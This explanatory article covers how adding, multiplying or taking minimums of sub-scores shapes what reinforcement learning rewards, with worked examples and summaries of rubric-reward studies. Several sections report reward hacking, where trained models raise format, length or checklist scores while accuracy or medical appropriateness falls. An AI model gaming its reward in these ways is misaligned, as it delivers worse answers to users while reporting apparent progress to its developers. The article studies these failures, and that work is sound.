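# Composite objectives for AI agents: how adding, averaging or multiplying scores changes what is rewarded

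## What a composite objective is

A composite objective combines several partial scores into a single number for an optimiser to improve. Developers of AI agents use one when no single measurement covers what they want. For example, an assistant that writes research reports should get its facts right, cite sources that support its claims, and keep the report to a reasonable length. The usual training methods optimise one number, so developers have to choose a formula that combines the three scores. They might add the scores, average them, multiply them, keep only the lowest, or count one only if another is high enough. The choice of formula can change which behaviour is rewarded most, even if the partial scores stay the same.

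The partial scores are called *sub-scores*, written $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and each lies between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The *aggregation rule* is the function $f$ that combines them into the composite objective, $R = f(s_1, \dots, s_n)$. Applying it is called *scalarisation* because the result is a scalar, or single number. Papers on language models tend to call the sub-scores rewards, channels or criteria, and the total "the reward". The most common rule is a weighted sum, $R = w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_n s_n$, which becomes the plain average when every weight is $1/n$. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, describe summing or averaging as the default way to combine checklist scores.

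Composite objectives are widely used. Developers who train language models to reason add a reward for a correct answer to a reward for format or length. DeepSeek-AI (2025) gave accuracy and format equal weight in *DeepSeek-R1*. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes adding all the rewards together as the standard approach. Where no program can check the answer, a second language model scores each response against a weighted checklist and the developers train on the combined score, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Designers of automated driving benchmarks combine measures such as route progress and collisions into one score.

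The weights in such sums are worth checking before training starts. For grade-school mathematics problems, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives 2.0 points for the right answer, 0.5 each for the required tags, the presence of a number and the expected structure, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning block and a non-empty answer block. A wrong answer that meets every format requirement therefore earns 1.7 of a possible 3.7 points. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger composite, for a model that transcribes document pages, with thirty-four weighted components, some of which are penalties.

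Small differences in the formula also affect the score. For example, a checklist might have 6 points for things a response should contain and 4 points for things it should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for every fault avoided and divides by all 10 points, so a blank response, which has no faults, scores 0.4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts points for faults and divides by the 6 positive points, so a blank response scores 0.

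Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. Suppose the marking model gives correctness 1 when a report is right and 0 when it is wrong, but gives citation support 0.9 when the sourcing is good and 0.7 when it is bad. With equal weights, getting the facts right then raises the composite score five times as much as getting the sources right. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's "reward gain" as its average score when satisfied minus its average score when unsatisfied, and derive that its effective weight is its nominal weight times this gain. Using the open model Mistral-7B as the judge, with scores expressed as probabilities, they measured an average gain of 0.71 with a variance of 0.13 across criteria, or a standard deviation of about 0.36. The gains therefore varied widely even though every score was between 0 and 1.

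### Four reports, four rules

Suppose the assistant has written four reports, and a marker has scored each for correctness, citation support and brevity. Report A is passable on all three. Report B is short and very well sourced but mostly wrong. Report C is completely wrong, though it is also short and well sourced. For example, it might answer the wrong question in a few sentences, each backed by a sound source. Report D is accurate and well sourced but too long.

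The mean is the sum of the three sub-scores divided by three, and the product is the three multiplied together. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product (the $n$-th root for $n$ sub-scores), and the minimum is the lowest of the three.

| Report | Correctness | Citation support | Brevity | Mean | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.216 | 0.600 | **0.600** |
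| B | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | **0.750** | 0.250 | 0.630 | 0.250 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.733 | **0.324** | **0.687** | 0.400 |

Which report wins depends on how the twelve scores are combined. B has the highest mean, D has the highest product and geometric mean, and A has the highest minimum. C also has a higher mean than A, even though C contains nothing correct and A is more right than wrong.

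The product and the geometric mean always rank reports in the same order, because taking a root preserves order. Only the scale differs, so a report with 0.6 on all three scores gets 0.6 under the geometric mean and 0.216 under the product. Neither gives correctness special weight. B still beats A on both, because its correctness of 0.25 is not close enough to zero to outweigh two perfect scores.

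We can rank B above C without an aggregation rule, because B scores higher on correctness and the same on citation support and brevity. The *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes in which no sub-score can rise unless another falls. A, B and D are on the front, and C is not. To choose among A, B and D, we have to decide how much correctness is worth in units of brevity or sourcing, and an aggregation rule is such a decision written as a formula. Being on the front is only a weak recommendation, since B is on it despite being mostly wrong.

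### Ranking a list and optimising a score

If an editor uses one of these rules to rank four finished reports, the most harm a poor rule can do is to put the worst of the four first, and for many sets of reports the rules give the same result anyway. An optimiser, however, produces new candidates, and it produces more of the kinds that the formula scores highest, including kinds of report that the person who wrote the formula never imagined.

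Training changes the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions or responses. For a language model, the policy is the probability of each possible response to a prompt. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the goal that the standard methods share, which is to raise the expected reward, the average of $R$ over the responses that the policy produces. When $R$ is the mean of three sub-scores, an extra 0.1 on any of them adds about 0.033 to $R$, however hard it was to get. The easiest gain therefore brings the most reward for the effort. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives an example from medical advice. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to stay hydrated can earn the same credit, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model may lack, while the reminder takes almost no effort. The paper presents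 this as an argument about the objective, which does not prove where any particular training run will end up.

Much of the recent evidence comes from training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses; DeepSeek-AI used 16 per question. Each response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, which GRPO converts into an *advantage*, $A_i = (r_i - \text{group mean}) / \text{group standard deviation}$. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. It then repeats the process with new responses. Suppose the four reports are the group and each report's reward is the mean of its sub-scores. The rewards are 0.600, 0.750, 0.667 and 0.733, with an average of 0.6875 and a standard deviation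 of 0.059. A gets an advantage of (0.600 − 0.6875) / 0.059, or −1.47, while B gets +1.05, C −0.35 and D +0.77.

The same calculation for each rule gives the following advantages.

| Rule used for the reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.47 | +1.05 | −0.35 | +0.77 |
| Product | +0.15 | +0.44 | −1.64 | +1.05 |
| Geometric mean | +0.43 | +0.54 | −1.72 | +0.75 |
| Minimum | +1.31 | −0.29 | −1.43 | +0.40 |

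(These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the group size, as Shen and colleagues write it. The worked values in Liu and colleagues imply division by one less than the group size, which would shrink every entry here by about 13% and change no sign.)

Under the mean, training pushes the policy away from A, the only one of the four reports without a serious fault, about four times as hard as it pushes away from C. The product and the geometric mean always rank reports in the same order, but training reinforces A three times as strongly under the geometric mean as under the product.

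C's small negative advantage in the first row does little to keep reports like it from being rewarded, because advantages depend on the rest of the group. Early in training, before the policy has found anything like B or D, a group might consist of three reports like A and one like C. Under the mean, C scores highest, by 0.067, so its advantage is +1.73 and each A's is −0.58. Under the product, C's advantage is −1.73. The size of C's lead under the mean doesn't matter, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale; a lead of 0.001 would also give +1.73. Some later variants of GRPO drop the division, as Liu and colleagues note, but C's advantage under the mean would still be positive, at +0.05. With the mean as reward, later groups will therefore contain more reports like C. An editor ranking the original list would not have foreseen this, because B and D were on it.

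*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in language models trained on mathematics problems. The models were trained with GRPO on an equally weighted sum of three sub-scores: accuracy, format and length control. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. By subtraction, the average of the other two sub-scores rose from about 0.59 to about 0.94. Short, well-formatted, wrong responses came to dominate, with sub-scores of (0, 1, 1), the same as report C.

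A sum does not always have this effect, because the outcome also depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues trained two models on the sum and tested both on three sets of competition-style problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was already good at mathematics, fell from 55.9% to 37.5% in average accuracy, while DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base rose from 8.5% to 15.9%. The weaker model probably improved because it had little accuracy to lose, and because learning to state an answer in the expected form helps a model that rarely did so before. Format scores rose sharply for both models, and nothing in the sum prevented accuracy from falling.

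The formula that combines sub-scores can create the wrong incentive even when the sub-scores are exact. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested a case with no measurement error. The model had to name the smallest set of facts that forced an access-control program to allow or block a request. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so a computer can check them all and score each answer exactly. The first reward gave more weight to including enough facts than to leaving out unnecessary ones, and the model trained on it padded its answers. *Procedure without Judgment* attributes the padding to the shape of the reward, since the verifier made no mistakes. The experiment was small, with a four-billion-parameter model and short training runs, but one case is enough to show that this can happen.

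### Proxies

Most sub-scores are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what people want. For example, a word count may stand in for readability, and a marking model's score for the citations may stand in for honest sourcing. The composite objective is also a proxy, for something like "a good report", and it can be a poor one even when the sub-scores are sound.

*Proxy failure* occurs when optimisation raises a proxy while the thing it stands for stalls or falls. It is also called Goodhart's law, or reward hacking when a trained agent does it. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines reward hacking more strictly, as raising an imperfect proxy reward at the expense of the true objective. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted checklist raised a small model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria that were not used in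 training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

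## Sums and averages: strong scores offset weak ones

In the weighted sum $R = w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_n s_n$, raising a sub-score $s_i$ by some amount raises $R$ by $w_i$ times that amount, regardless of how high $s_i$ already is or what the other sub-scores are. The weights therefore set fixed exchange rates between sub-scores, so a loss of 0.1 in $s_i$ leaves $R$ unchanged if $s_j$ rises by $0.1 \times w_i / w_j$.

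Suppose a developer gives the report-writing assistant weights of 0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for citation support and 0.2 for brevity. A fall of 0.1 in correctness lowers the total by 0.05, and a rise of 0.25 in brevity restores it. An editor might accept that trade when correctness falls from 1.0 to 0.9, since the report is still nearly all right, but refuse it when correctness falls from 0.6 to 0.5, if readers could then no longer rely on the report. Both falls lower the total by the same amount, whatever weights the developer chooses.

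*Compensation*, making up for a low sub-score with a high one, has a limit because no sub-score can exceed 1. If a sub-score is either 0 or 1 and its weight is larger than all the other weights together, a response that fails it cannot outscore one that passes. The mathematics reward in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* meets this condition, with 2.0 points for a right answer and at most 1.7 for everything else. But when every response in a GRPO group is wrong, the format points alone decide which ones training reinforces. The guarantee also fails for graded sub-scores. With weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.2 on each of two other sub-scores, a report that is half right and otherwise perfect scores 0.70, while a report that is fully right but gets zero on the other two scores 0.60.

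Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of passed criteria can receive the same reward. With four equally weighted criteria, a response can pass exactly two in six ways, and all six score 0.5, whether or not the pair includes the most important criterion.

### Units and the number of terms

The effect of a weight depends on the units of its sub-score. Suppose an agent's reward is its accuracy, between 0 and 1, minus 0.1 for every minute it takes. If a programmer starts measuring time in seconds but keeps the weight at 0.1, each minute subtracts 6 points, and the agent does best by stopping immediately.

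Even when every score is on a scale from 0 to 1, the choice of endpoints affects how much each score counts. If a brevity score falls linearly from 1 for an empty report to 0 for a report of 10,000 words, cutting 500 words adds 0.05. If it reaches 0 at 2,000 words, the same cut adds 0.25. By choosing the lower endpoint, the developer has in effect multiplied the weight on brevity by five.

Equalising the scales can even make a ranking worse. Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale each criterion so that failing responses averaged 0 and passing responses averaged 1, which removed the differences in reward gain between criteria. They then counted how often the summed scores correctly ordered a whole group of responses by the number of criteria each one really met. With raw scores from Mistral-7B, rescaling lowered that share from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to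 12.4% on another. This is partly because stretching a small gap between pass and fail to 1 also enlarges the judge's random errors. A narrow gap may mean that the judge can barely tell a pass from a fail, and then a low effective weight is useful.

A sum and an average of a fixed number of terms rank responses identically, because the average is the sum divided by a constant. Most checklist rewards are sums or averages of this kind. *Rubrics as Rewards* divides by the total weight to make rewards comparable across prompts with checklists of different lengths, but this doesn't change which response to a given prompt scores highest.

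Summing and averaging reward different behavior when the agent chooses the number of terms. Suppose each factual claim in a report earns a point if a source supports it. A report with nine supported claims out of ten has a sum of 9 and an average of 0.90, while one with twenty out of thirty has a sum of 20 and an average of 0.67. Adding a claim raises the expected sum if the claim has any chance of being supported, but it raises the expected average only if that chance exceeds the current average.

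*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models rewarded for making few errors learned to give brief, uninformative answers. Rewarding the number of claims instead produced the lowest accuracy of the variants on three factuality benchmarks.

Averaging does not rule out padding either, because adding a very safe claim usually raises the average. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), one reward combined precision (the share of claims with support) and detail (the number of supported claims). Both rose, partly because the model added true but general statements that were less relevant to the question. Its answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with the untrained model's. When the reward combined precision and relevance instead, they won 54.4%. But a relevance term has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from adding irrelevant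 claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that the FactGRPO reward, which has a relevance term, still rose with the number of true claims that did not address the prompt.

The terms in a sum can also be scores for the steps of a solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a process reward model, which scores each step separately. When they credited each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards, the possible total grew with the number of steps. Opening steps that planned the solution scored well, and the model learned to write those steps without solving the problem.

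### Outcomes that no weights select

Some outcomes on the Pareto front can never have the highest weighted sum, however the developer sets the weights. Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes on two sub-scores: (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). With weights $w$ and $1 - w$, the totals are $w$, $0.4$ and $1 - w$. Since $w$ and $1 - w$ sum to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so the balanced outcome never has the highest total. A developer who gradually raises $w$ in search of a compromise will see the top-scoring outcome jump from (0, 1) to (1, 0) at $w = 0.5$.

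Report A, which scores 0.6 on correctness, citation support and brevity, is in the same position. Its total is 0.6 under any weights that add up to 1. Report B, with (0.25, 1, 1), scores higher than A unless the weight on correctness is at least 0.53. Report D, with (0.9, 0.9, 0.4), scores higher than A unless the weight on brevity is at least 0.6. At least one of them always outscores A, because two weights that large would add up to more than 1.

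A graph of the two sub-scores shows why. All the outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last attainable outcome. The point (0.4, 0.4) lies below the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), so the line always touches one of the ends last. A balanced outcome of (0.6, 0.6) would lie above the segment, and equal weights would select it. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the standard term *supported* for an outcome on the front that some weighted sum selects. Supported outcomes lie on the boundary of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the outcomes.

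*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that any outcome that maximises a weighted sum is on the Pareto front if all the weights are positive. It also states that every outcome on the front maximises the sum for some choice of weights if the attainable outcomes, together with everything worse than them, form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). Otherwise, weighted sums can miss whole stretches of the front. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that when the front bends inwards along its entire length, weighted sums can reach only its two ends. It warns against using them when the shape of the front is unknown, as it usually is before an agent is trained.

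This is a defect only if the developer wants the balanced outcome. If the two sub-scores are money earned in two markets, (1, 0) is better than (0.4, 0.4).

### When a sum is the right rule

A sum suits goods that are substitutes, meaning more of one makes up for less of another at a steady rate. For example, an agent that manages a company's computing costs might save money on storage or on processing. A dollar saved is worth the same from either source, so requiring a balance between them would waste money. Many cases are less obvious, and decision theorists have a formal test for additive preferences, based on whether people's trade-offs among some goods change with the level of the others.

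Sums are also easy to inspect. A developer can see how much each term contributed to a total, find the one that rose during training, and debate a single weight with a colleague. *Rubrics as Rewards* compares the weighted sum with a method in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives the response one mark out of ten. The single mark gave better results overall. The paper describes fixed sums as more controllable and easier to interpret, but notes that they can be brittle and hard to tune, and that the choice depends on the application.

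The third argument for sums is that they let a model learn from partial success. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an untrained model meets between three and six of them. If a response earns credit only by meeting all ten, every response scores 0, so all the advantages in a GRPO group are zero and the model learns nothing. A sum scores a response that meets six requirements higher than one that meets three, so training can begin.

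Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, provide some evidence that strict rules can produce worse results. They compared a plain weighted sum with a strict rule that removes the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails. Across three benchmarks, the sum averaged 66.4 against the strict rule's 64.0 with one model, and 66.6 against 64.1 with another, although a graded version of the prerequisite rule beat both. The strict rule may have done worse because it removes partial credit, or because it magnifies judging errors, since one wrong verdict on a prerequisite also removes the credit for everything that depends on it.

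### Rubric rewards and the ProRubric experiments

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests what happens when a sum is the wrong rule for rubric rewards, which score responses against a weighted checklist. The researchers used GRPO to train two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions. Each question had its own checklist, usually of about thirty criteria. They trained for 300 steps with eight responses per question and repeated the main runs with three random seeds.

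The researchers evaluated the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, using two measures. *Rubric coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed checklist for each conversation, the same kind of measure as the training reward. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the response reflects the right decision for the particular user, for example whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a different model from the training judge, scored both measures.

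The 4B model trained on the weighted sum gained 5.5 points in coverage but lost 28.1 in appropriateness, which fell to less than half its starting value. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Much of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint.

The 4B model's answers also grew from an average of about 3,000 characters to 11,700. One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

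#### Scoring edits before any training

The researchers could see this incentive in the reward before training any model. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to resemble what the trained models did, and measured how the reward changed. The table gives the changes, in points out of 100, for the plain sum and two grouped rewards. A grouped reward counts a set of related criteria only when all of them hold. The first keeps the wording of the criteria. The second, called ProRubric (short for protocol-level rubrics), rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit.

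| Edit to the answer | Sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing moved every reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. Under the sum, mentioning a checklist item without using it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by less than one. An answer that made both changes would probably score higher. Grouping removed the reward for merely mentioning items, but it did much less to penalize omissions. Even under ProRubric, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 2.2 points.

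#### What a criterion is worth inside a group

Equation 3 of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the change in incentives. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model meets criterion $i$. Under the plain sum, raising $p_i$ adds to the expected reward at the rate $w_i / \sum_j w_j$, whatever else the response contains. Now put criterion $i$ in a group $G$ that carries the combined weight of its members, $W_G$, and give the group's credit only when all of them hold. Let $W$ be the weight of all the groups together. If the criteria hold independently of one another, the rate becomes

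$$\frac{W_G}{W} \times \prod_{j \in G,\ j \neq i} p_j .$$

The fraction is the group's share of the total weight. The product is the probability that the rest of the group holds.

When twelve equally weighted criteria are summed, each is worth 1/12, or 0.083. Suppose they are instead split into three groups of four, and a group earns credit only if all four criteria are met. If the model meets each of the other three criteria in a group 90% of the time, the fourth is worth $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9^3 = 0.243$, almost three times as much as under the sum. If it meets each of the others 30% of the time, the fourth is worth only 0.009. The model therefore gains much more from completing a nearly finished group than from meeting one more criterion in a group it mostly fails. The same formula may explain why deleting the key recommendation lowered the score so little, since a group that has already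 failed has no credit left to lose. Real criteria are not independent, so these numbers are only a guide.

Grouping criteria reduces compensation but does not end it, because the group scores are still added together. In the paper's example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric combined the 32 criteria for this question into four groups: emergency recognition (weight 59), possible diagnoses (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). A response that fails to send the patient for urgent care but passes the other three groups still earns 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

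#### Changing only the aggregation

The researchers then trained the 4B model on different versions of the reward. The table gives the average over three seeds, except for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
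| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, critical criteria reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |

The sum is best compared with the two rewards that kept every criterion word for word. Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the sum had lost, and asking the judge for one overall mark recovered 10.7. Both also had higher coverage than the sum, so the gain in appropriateness did not come from learning less.

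Answer length does not explain the fall in appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. ProRubric's answers scored higher than the shortened ones despite being longer, averaging 9,800 characters against 6,800. The *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving away from its behaviour before training, helped only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. With the penalty set to 0.04, the model's answers were 4,100 characters long and coverage rose by less than two points.

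The result also held with a second judge from another model family, GPT-5.6-luna. It scored the untrained model at 33.7, the model trained on the summed reward at 14.4, ProRubric at 20.3, and the version with grouped criteria in their original wording at 22.4. When the judges compared answers without seeing any checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the summed-reward model in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

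Changing the weights did not fix the summed score. After the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria, and turned needless tests into a penalty, appropriateness was 25.3. But critical criteria made up only 13.5% of the checklist. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the tripled ones would still have held less than 40% of the positive weight, so the rest could have outweighed them. Weighting the critical criteria much more heavily might have worked better.

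Partial credit within groups and the single overall mark both worked about as well as "all must hold", so these results do not show that the strict rule is best. In the grouped versions, the judge reads all the criteria in a group and returns one verdict, and no program multiplies separate marks. Some of the improvement may come from the judge considering related points together. In the single-group version, all eight responses received the same reward in about two-thirds of the GRPO groups, which illustrates the learning problem with strict rules.

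### Missing criteria and other limits

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reported a similar reversal earlier in 2026 and attributed it to what the checklists leave out. A panel of models that could see the checklist preferred a model trained with a strong judge on medical questions to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the checklist, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. In the paper's checklists, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. A model can raise such a score by adding material, and it loses little if the material is irrelevant or false.

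The ProRubric experiments support both explanations. Regrouping unchanged criteria helped, so omissions from the checklist cannot be the whole cause. But the researchers also kept the sum and added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. That raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1. The new criterion covers almost the same qualities as the physicians' criteria, so this was an easy test to pass, but it does suggest that including the right terms makes a sum much better.

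Models assigned all the appropriateness scores using physicians' criteria, and no clinician graded the trained models' answers. On a separate set of responses that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement, close to the average physician's 0.65, but the gap was wider on complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57. The trained models were small, and each test covered a single reply, whereas a doctor would often ask a question first.

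None of the rewards taught the model much while preserving its original appropriateness. ProRubric's 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to adding scores across groups, which still rewards extra material. In medicine, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric's HealthBench score closely, but it lowered accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, by 5.7 points in medicine and 5.1 in science. The examples came from the same collection as the medical training questions, so the data is less likely to have caused the collapse in appropriateness.

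The effect was smaller outside medicine, and it reversed in writing. To compare fields, the researchers measured appropriateness with four general criteria, such as whether a response deals with the main request first. The summed reward lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better than the sum in all four fields, but in science most of its advantage depended on rewriting the criteria. It recovered 7.5 points there, while changing the aggregation alone recovered at most 3.2. The science checklists require items such as a derivation, which a model cannot satisfy by naming a term. They were also much shorter than the others, with 7.5 criteria on average, so the experiment cannot show whether the subject or the style of checklist caused the difference.

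The summed reward scored slightly higher than ProRubric on ResearchQA, a test of how much of a research literature an answer covers, by 62.9 to 61.1 with the 4B model and 65.8 to 64.9 with the 8B model. Each relevant method an answer lists has some value on its own, so this task is much closer to the conditions under which adding points makes sense.

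## Products and geometric means: a score near zero cancels the rest

Under a weighted sum, an extra 0.1 of brevity is worth as much in a false report as in an accurate one. Under a product, $P = s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n$, it is worth more in the accurate one. If the other sub-scores stay fixed, a small rise in $s_i$ raises $P$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial s_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} s_j ,$$

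which is the product of the other sub-scores, or $P / s_i$ when $s_i$ is above zero.

Report B has correctness of 0.25 and perfect scores for citation support and brevity. Adding 0.1 to correctness raises its product by 0.1, while losing 0.1 of brevity lowers it by only 0.025. For small changes, an optimiser can give up almost four units of brevity for each unit of correctness and still raise the product. In report D, with scores of (0.9, 0.9, 0.4), the product rises by 0.81 per unit of brevity but only 0.36 per unit of correctness. Raising the lowest score always increases the product fastest per unit, so optimisation tends to work on the weakest score unless it is much harder to raise.

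In a product, equal percentage gains count equally, so raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same effect as raising it from 0.5 to 1. A gain in one score can still make up for a loss in another, but the gain needed grows as the other score falls. If correctness drops from 0.6 to 0.3, some other score has to double to make up for it, which is impossible for a score already above 0.5 if the maximum is 1.

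The geometric mean $G$ of $n$ scores changes with each score $s_i$ at the rate $G / (n s_i)$. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) derives this rate for a reward equal to the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives to the $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) of a reference answer. Multiplying the rate by the token's probability gives $G/T$ for every token, so a 1% relative rise in a token's probability has the same effect on the reward whether the token was likely or unlikely.

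Weights in a product have to be exponents, as in $s_1^{w_1} \times \dots \times s_n^{w_n}$, because multiplying a factor by 2 would double every response's total and change no ranking. With an exponent of $w_i$, a 1% rise in $s_i$ raises the total by about $w_i$%. Report B beats report A under the plain product, but if the other two exponents stay at 1, A wins once the exponent on correctness exceeds about 1.17. Correctness then has about 37% of the total weight, compared with the 53% it needs in a weighted sum for A to win.

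Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which some training methods use directly. It also shows which balanced outcomes a product can select. No weighted sum selects the middle outcome of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), but the product does, because it scores that outcome 0.16 and the other two 0. However, a product cannot select every balanced outcome. For (1, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 1), the products are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.30, and no choice of exponents gives the middle one the highest score.

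### How strong the veto is

A factor of exactly zero makes the product zero, whatever the other scores are. This *veto* puts report C last. A factor close to zero has a weaker effect than people often expect. A report that scores 0.01 on correctness and 1 on the other two criteria has a geometric mean of 0.215, so it ranks above a report that scores 0.2 on all three.

Each factor a developer adds to a product makes a near-zero score on any one factor even easier to outweigh. With three factors, a response that scores 0.1 on one and 1 on the rest ranks the same as a response that scores 0.46 on everything. With ten factors, it ranks the same as one that scores 0.79 on everything.

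*C-MORAL* (2026) trains language models to improve several properties of a molecule at once. It uses the geometric mean to enforce all its constraints together and describes this mean as a continuous approximation of the minimum. The approximation is loose when scores stay well above zero. For example, B scores slightly higher than A under the geometric mean but much lower under the minimum.

### Units, zero points and signs

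Multiplying every value of a sub-score by the same positive number leaves a product's ranking unchanged. Suppose a developer scores an agent by dividing its accuracy by the time it takes. Switching from minutes to seconds divides every total by 60, which changes neither the ranking nor the GRPO advantages. Under a sum, the same switch can change both.

Adding a constant to every score can change which outcome has the higher product. Suppose two outcomes score (1, 5) and (2, 3). Their products are 5 and 6, so the second ranks higher. Adding 2 to every score gives (3, 7) and (4, 5), with products of 21 and 20, so the first ranks higher. Before the addition, the second outcome's first score is twice as high as the first outcome's, which outweighs its second score being 40% lower. Afterward, its first score is only a third higher, which doesn't outweigh its second score being about 29% lower.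 A sum ranks the first outcome higher in both cases.

When a judge gives marks from 1 to 5, no mark is zero, so one bad mark cannot bring the product to zero. A response with marks of (1, 5, 5) scores 25 and beats one with marks of (2, 3, 4), which scores 24. If the developer subtracts 1 from each mark so that the worst possible mark is 0, the first response scores 0 and the second scores 6.

Changing the units of a score leaves a product's ranking intact only if zero stays in the same place. Time and money have natural zeros, but someone has to choose whether a brevity score reaches zero at 10,000 words or at 2,000, and that choice can change the ranking. Multiplying also does little to penalize bad sourcing if a judge gives 0.9 for good sourcing and 0.7 for bad. Sourcing can then change the total by at most 29%, while a correctness score of zero makes the total zero.

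Multiplying scores doesn't work with negative values unless they are corrected first. Scores of −2 and −3 multiply to 6, so an outcome that is bad on both measures beats one with scores of 1 and 5, which multiply to 5. Checklist scores that subtract points for faults can fall below zero, so a developer has to shift or clip them before multiplying. Either correction involves choosing which score counts as zero.

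A factor with no upper limit can dominate the product. If the reward is accuracy divided by time in seconds, an agent that is right 90% of the time and takes 60 seconds earns 0.015 per question, while one that guesses in one second and is right 10% of the time earns 0.1. Capping the factor or taking its logarithm reduces this effect, though a logarithm can be negative.

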